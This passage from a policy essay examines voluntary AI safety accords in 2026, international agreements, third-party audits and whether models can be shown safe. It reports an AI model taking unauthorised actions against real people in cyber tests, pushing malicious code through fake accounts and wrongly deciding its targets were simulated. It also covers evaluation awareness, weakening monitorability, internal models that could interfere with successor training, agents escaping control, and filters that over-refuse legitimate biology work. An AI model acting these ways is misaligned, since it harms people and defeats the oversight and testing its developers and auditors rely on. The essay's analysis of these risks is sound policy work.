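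| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what to test, when to finish and whether to publish |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious finding |

By early December, the accord had produced a timetable, but the deadlines were still to come. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that companies had taken or promised some of the steps before they signed. Their existing work is therefore not evidence that the accord changed anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary. The sequence is also awkward, because companies have to hire auditors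 a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committees may meet to review compliance before any auditor has reported.

A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States criticises the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Agreements with that committee must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and develop standards. The criticism is mostly fair, although the accord's last sentence says the companies "are committed to doing this".

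### Arguments over the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a valuable building block. Companies can adapt their controls as models change and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit may find a weakness before it hurts anybody. If something still goes wrong, the records should help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

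Cato also suggests that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce them by treating a company that breaks them as having deceived its customers. That is uncertain, because the commission has limited power to impose fines and has recently been reluctant to pursue AI companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also observes that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

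Cato has two main doubts about the accord. A new developer that never signed it may not have to follow it, and officials might punish a company arbitrarily, for instance with export controls, because the accord does not define the government's powers. Clear legislation could address both problems, so even a sympathetic reading of the accord somewhat supports making it law.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of the accord, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and other Democrats in Congress continued to call for stronger protections. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should trust companies so much after the summer's hacking incidents,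 but his colleague Shri Narayanan thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom that companies need to innovate, including in safety.

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the pact with the promises companies made to President Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, says the administration knew they would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. This supports the idea that promises lead to rules, but Trump revoked the order after returning to office, so the rules did not outlast Biden's presidency.

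### Has the accord delayed a law?

The accord's signatories include the leading American frontier developers, but each decides how strict its own controls will be. This combination of wide participation and weak requirements worked well for companies in the packaging experiments. Some politicians already treat such promises as an alternative to legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress propose mandatory safeguards.

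The accord has not necessarily delayed a federal law. Trump already opposed one, and on the day of the signing he promised not to limit AI's development. Johnson also told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was elusive. A strict law was unlikely in 2026 with or without the accord. Warren and the other critics also kept asking for one. Outside Washington, California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the signing, and the European Commission continued questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

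The accord may matter more after the next serious incident, or under a president who is willing to sign a law. Opponents of a bill could then argue that the industry already has the problem under control, while supporters could answer that six companies signed a document that anticipates legislation. An analysis in National Law Review describes a possible law. Congress could require companies to keep certain internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls, and give the results to a board committee. Regulators could then set minimum standards for auditors' independence and methods, while companies and auditors settled many of the technical details.

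The trial's usefulness to legislators depends largely on the audits. Malhotra thinks the power of shallow promises makes it more important for outside bodies to check what companies do and tell the public. The accord provides for audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results. If companies keep the reports secret, legislators will learn that audits are possible but not what the auditors found. Congress could limit any delay by passing a law that takes effect on a fixed date unless companies have published satisfactory audits by then.

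### Paris, the United Nations and Manchester

Governments outside the United States made similar choices that autumn. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

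Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Companies can therefore choose the promises that suit them. The Paris Call is very unlikely to have delayed a law in France, where the EU's AI Act already applies and requires more. It may matter more in countries without such a law.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He wants the framework to be backed by independent oversight, which would make it stronger than the Paris Call. But he can't compel countries to agree, and they could meet his deadline with another vague declaration.

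On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These overlap with the White House accord, but Burnham is asking governments to agree on them.

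Britain is also the clearest case where an international promise may delay a national law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His argument is reasonable because Britain can't control most frontier developers alone, and a shared standard would make it harder for them to avoid the rules by moving. But if the bill waits for the compact, developers will probably release several more generations of models before Britain has binding rules for them.

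## Could both conditions be met and AI still be unsafe?

Even if every country passed a good law, regulators enforced it, and everyone who builds frontier models meant well, harm would still be possible, as at the hospital whose purchasing agent split a large order into small ones. The amount of harm would depend partly on whether anyone could tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### Can anyone tell whether a model is safe?

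In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It thinks the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has discovered. If it is wrong about some of this, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the damage. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For instance, models might notice tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

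In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

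A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if the assessment would also clear most dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and that an assessment clears 95% of safe models. If it also clears 80% of dangerous ones, a model that passes still has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the original 10%. If it clears only 10% of dangerous models, the chance falls to 1.2%. METR was unsure which kind of assessment Anthropic had.

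The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers were not the first to find a gap between Anthropic's evidence and its confidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that a February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

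Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved better because of it, and a model just as suspicious in ordinary use might behave the same way there. But good test results alone can't show whether a model is well behaved or only careful when it suspects a test.

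When the institute tested the earlier Mythos 5 in July, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models have done better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising that they are being tested.

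Bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

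Developers could rely less on tests if monitoring programs reliably caught dangerous behaviour by AI systems in use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. An author at Redwood Research, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, is unsure whether today's techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year from now.

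The evidence of danger has weaknesses too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many misalignment studies that interpret models in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. That is a good reason to doubt particular alarming results, but it doesn't make a model safe. For now, METR has given the best reason for confidence, which is that the models can't yet do enough damage, but developers are working hard to make them more capable.

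### What would an auditor need to see?

If developers can misjudge their own models, somebody else should check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a proper third-party audit would involve. Auditors would examine a model's internal workings, how the developer trained it and how the company divides its computing power. They would also read records of safety decisions and interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because even a well-built model can do harm if the company tests it on a badly isolated machine.

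Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives auditors more private information and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. Regulators have to account for deception because they can't assume that every developer means well.

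Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

Preparing for an audit can uncover problems before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's own search had missed a set of test records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained its fourth intrusion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

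On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, including company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

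Public regulators have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. If it sent six people to each developer, as METR has to Anthropic, it could cover six companies and would have nobody left to read the other companies' reports. The unit can hire more people and use outside auditors for some of the work, but governments compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer has joined California's emergency services office, so some of the expertise does reach the state.

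Even an auditor with good access may be unable to share what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

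The tradeoff is real, though this way of resolving it suits Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would work if regulators had enough staff who could understand the audit.

Auditors must also be independent of the companies they examine. METR accepts no payment from these companies, but much of its work depends on access and computing credits they supply (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron fraud to oversee auditors of company accounts. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from being too lenient.

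### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British Royal Commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

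AI legislators must choose between acting early and waiting to learn more, which *Trust but Verify* calls the "evidence dilemma." California responds by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose evidence about the results, and giving the state power to check it. Collingridge gave similar advice. He thought that since nobody can predict the harms, society should prefer decisions that it can recognize as wrong and easily reverse.

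This advice works best when a technology changes slowly enough for the evidence to arrive in time. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. The speedup was probably due in large part to help from AI. If the doubled pace holds, a law that takes two years to pass will come after what used to be four years of progress.

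Warning signs can also be hard to recognise when they appear. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic did not disclose that it had met the threshold until 10 November. If the July models had already crossed it, the warning came nearly four months late, even though Anthropic was looking for it and had outside help.

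Delay is most dangerous when the harm is permanent. A penalty can't bring back the victims of an epidemic, and a court order can't retrieve a stolen model once thieves have copied it. Penalties and court orders can only deter such harms, and deterrence depends on what the developer believes about the risk beforehand.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million precaution would prevent it. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking. But if the developer sincerely puts the chance at one in ten thousand, it expects to pay only $10 million, and the precaution doesn't seem worthwhile. A larger fine would help only if it were more than five times the damage and the developer could pay it. Honest mistakes of this kind would remain even if every developer were responsible.

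A rule that applies before release can require a precaution even if the developer thinks it is unnecessary. But whoever writes the rule has to know which precaution is needed, and may well misjudge the risk if the developer's best experts did. Releasing a model in stages partly solves this and fits Collingridge's advice, because a developer can withdraw access from a hundred customers more easily than from a hundred million. Staged release doesn't help if the damage happens during testing.

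### Models beyond the law's reach

National laws don't cover every developer. The EU can regulate foreign companies that want to sell in Europe, but it has little influence over one that doesn't. A developer might also follow its own country's rules conscientiously and still build something dangerous. China's tests, for example, mostly measure what chatbots tell the public.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. A court can punish the company that published the weights, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. If open models trail the best closed ones by a hypothetical nine months, training Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest model to refuse a dangerous task keeps that capability from criminals for about nine months. The delay is useful if others use it to prepare.

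Some of the most capable models are never released to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covers one that Anthropic was using internally in the summer of 2026. An internal model can have access to the company's code and computers, which could let it interfere with the training of its successors. A rule that takes effect only at release would not cover this period. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, complains that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy contains nothing binding about internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the framework as a way to keep flexibility.

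METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot external assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control. Participation was voluntary, so the assessment covered only companies willing to be examined. The law could make such assessments compulsory for these companies, but an international agreement would be needed to require them of a developer in a country that does not want inspectors.

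### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think these gaps are too serious for care and regulation to fill. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but nobody chooses the goals that form, and these may only resemble what the developers wanted. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sugar because sweet foods contained energy, then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence with goals slightly different from ours would have reasons to take control of the world's resources, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to succeed.

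Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. Researchers can practise on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. They therefore want a worldwide halt, enforced by treaty. Under the treaty, no one could keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

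METR's review gives this position some support, because a safety case that depends on models being weak will fail when they become strong. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded tampering, an example of people creating goals by accident. But METR's inability to rule out misalignment does not show that misalignment is certain, and Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident of disaster than this evidence warrants. Whether to accept their view depends mainly on how much we can learn about stronger models from weaker ones. Better training made severely harmful actions much rarer in Anthropic's simulation, so we can learn something from weaker models, but no one can show that it will apply to a system that understands the test better than its examiners do.

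A halt would be very hard to achieve, since the American and Chinese governments have both dismissed calls for even a slowdown. It would also need rules for ending it, because an impossible standard of proof would make the halt permanent, and people would lose whatever medicines and other benefits advanced AI might bring. Yudkowsky and Soares still support regulation, and they want the strictest binding rule of all because they think the responsible design choice at present is not to build.

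### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw nearly the opposite lesson. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast it changes the world. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They want institutions to reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

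Kapoor and Narayanan gave one reason for this in an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so no amount of training will make a model refuse only the frauds. Email filters and banks' security checks have more context, and they work whichever model wrote the message. The same reasoning favours repairing software before anyone attacks it, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Unlike a law on frontier developers, these measures also protect people from foreign and open-weight models.

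However, preparation takes time, and developers partly control how much time there is. Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence, and he says many companies secured their systems as a result. If Anthropic had released the models to everyone in February, attackers would have had them as soon as defenders did. Resilience and responsible release therefore support each other. If a government relied on resilience alone, the least patient developer would decide how long defenders had to prepare.

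Resilience is also easier to build in some areas than in others. A company can install a software repair in a day, but vaccinating a whole country takes much longer, and some hospitals still run software that nobody maintains. Resilience makes sense as a defence against many moderately harmful attacks, but it is weaker against a system that can find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them. Kapoor and his colleagues consider such a system much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

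### When rules make AI less safe

Strict regulation can itself reduce safety. Its critics worry about capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and they have some recent evidence. In autumn 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz, who usually favours stronger rules, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin argued that the bill also made it extremely difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Companies know the most about frontier models, so legislators can't sensibly exclude them from drafting. But legislators can publish the drafts and ask people with no stake in the outcome to examine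 them.

Safeguards can also obstruct the people who protect us. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their more permissive models. Suppose a million people ask questions about biology and ten of them want a weapon. A filter that wrongly stops 2% of honest users will block about 20,000 of them to catch the ten. Preventing an epidemic may justify that, but some of the 20,000 could be working on vaccines. A law that required filters to miss almost no threats would impose a similar filter on every developer, and Congress might take years to relax the law after somebody invented a better filter.

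A badly chosen legal standard can reward dangerous behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail people who need to know where to find help. If the law required a high refusal rate, developers would have a reason to build that model. Regulators can reduce this danger by measuring harm directly and revising their tests often, though that again requires expert staff.

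The last worry is that regulation could concentrate the industry. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Small developers may give up, leaving a few companies with more power over the technology and the officials who regulate it. Inspectors would have fewer companies to visit, but a flaw in one popular model would affect more people. California and New York largely avoid this problem by applying their full requirements only to large developers, but a small developer can also train a dangerous model and publish its weights.
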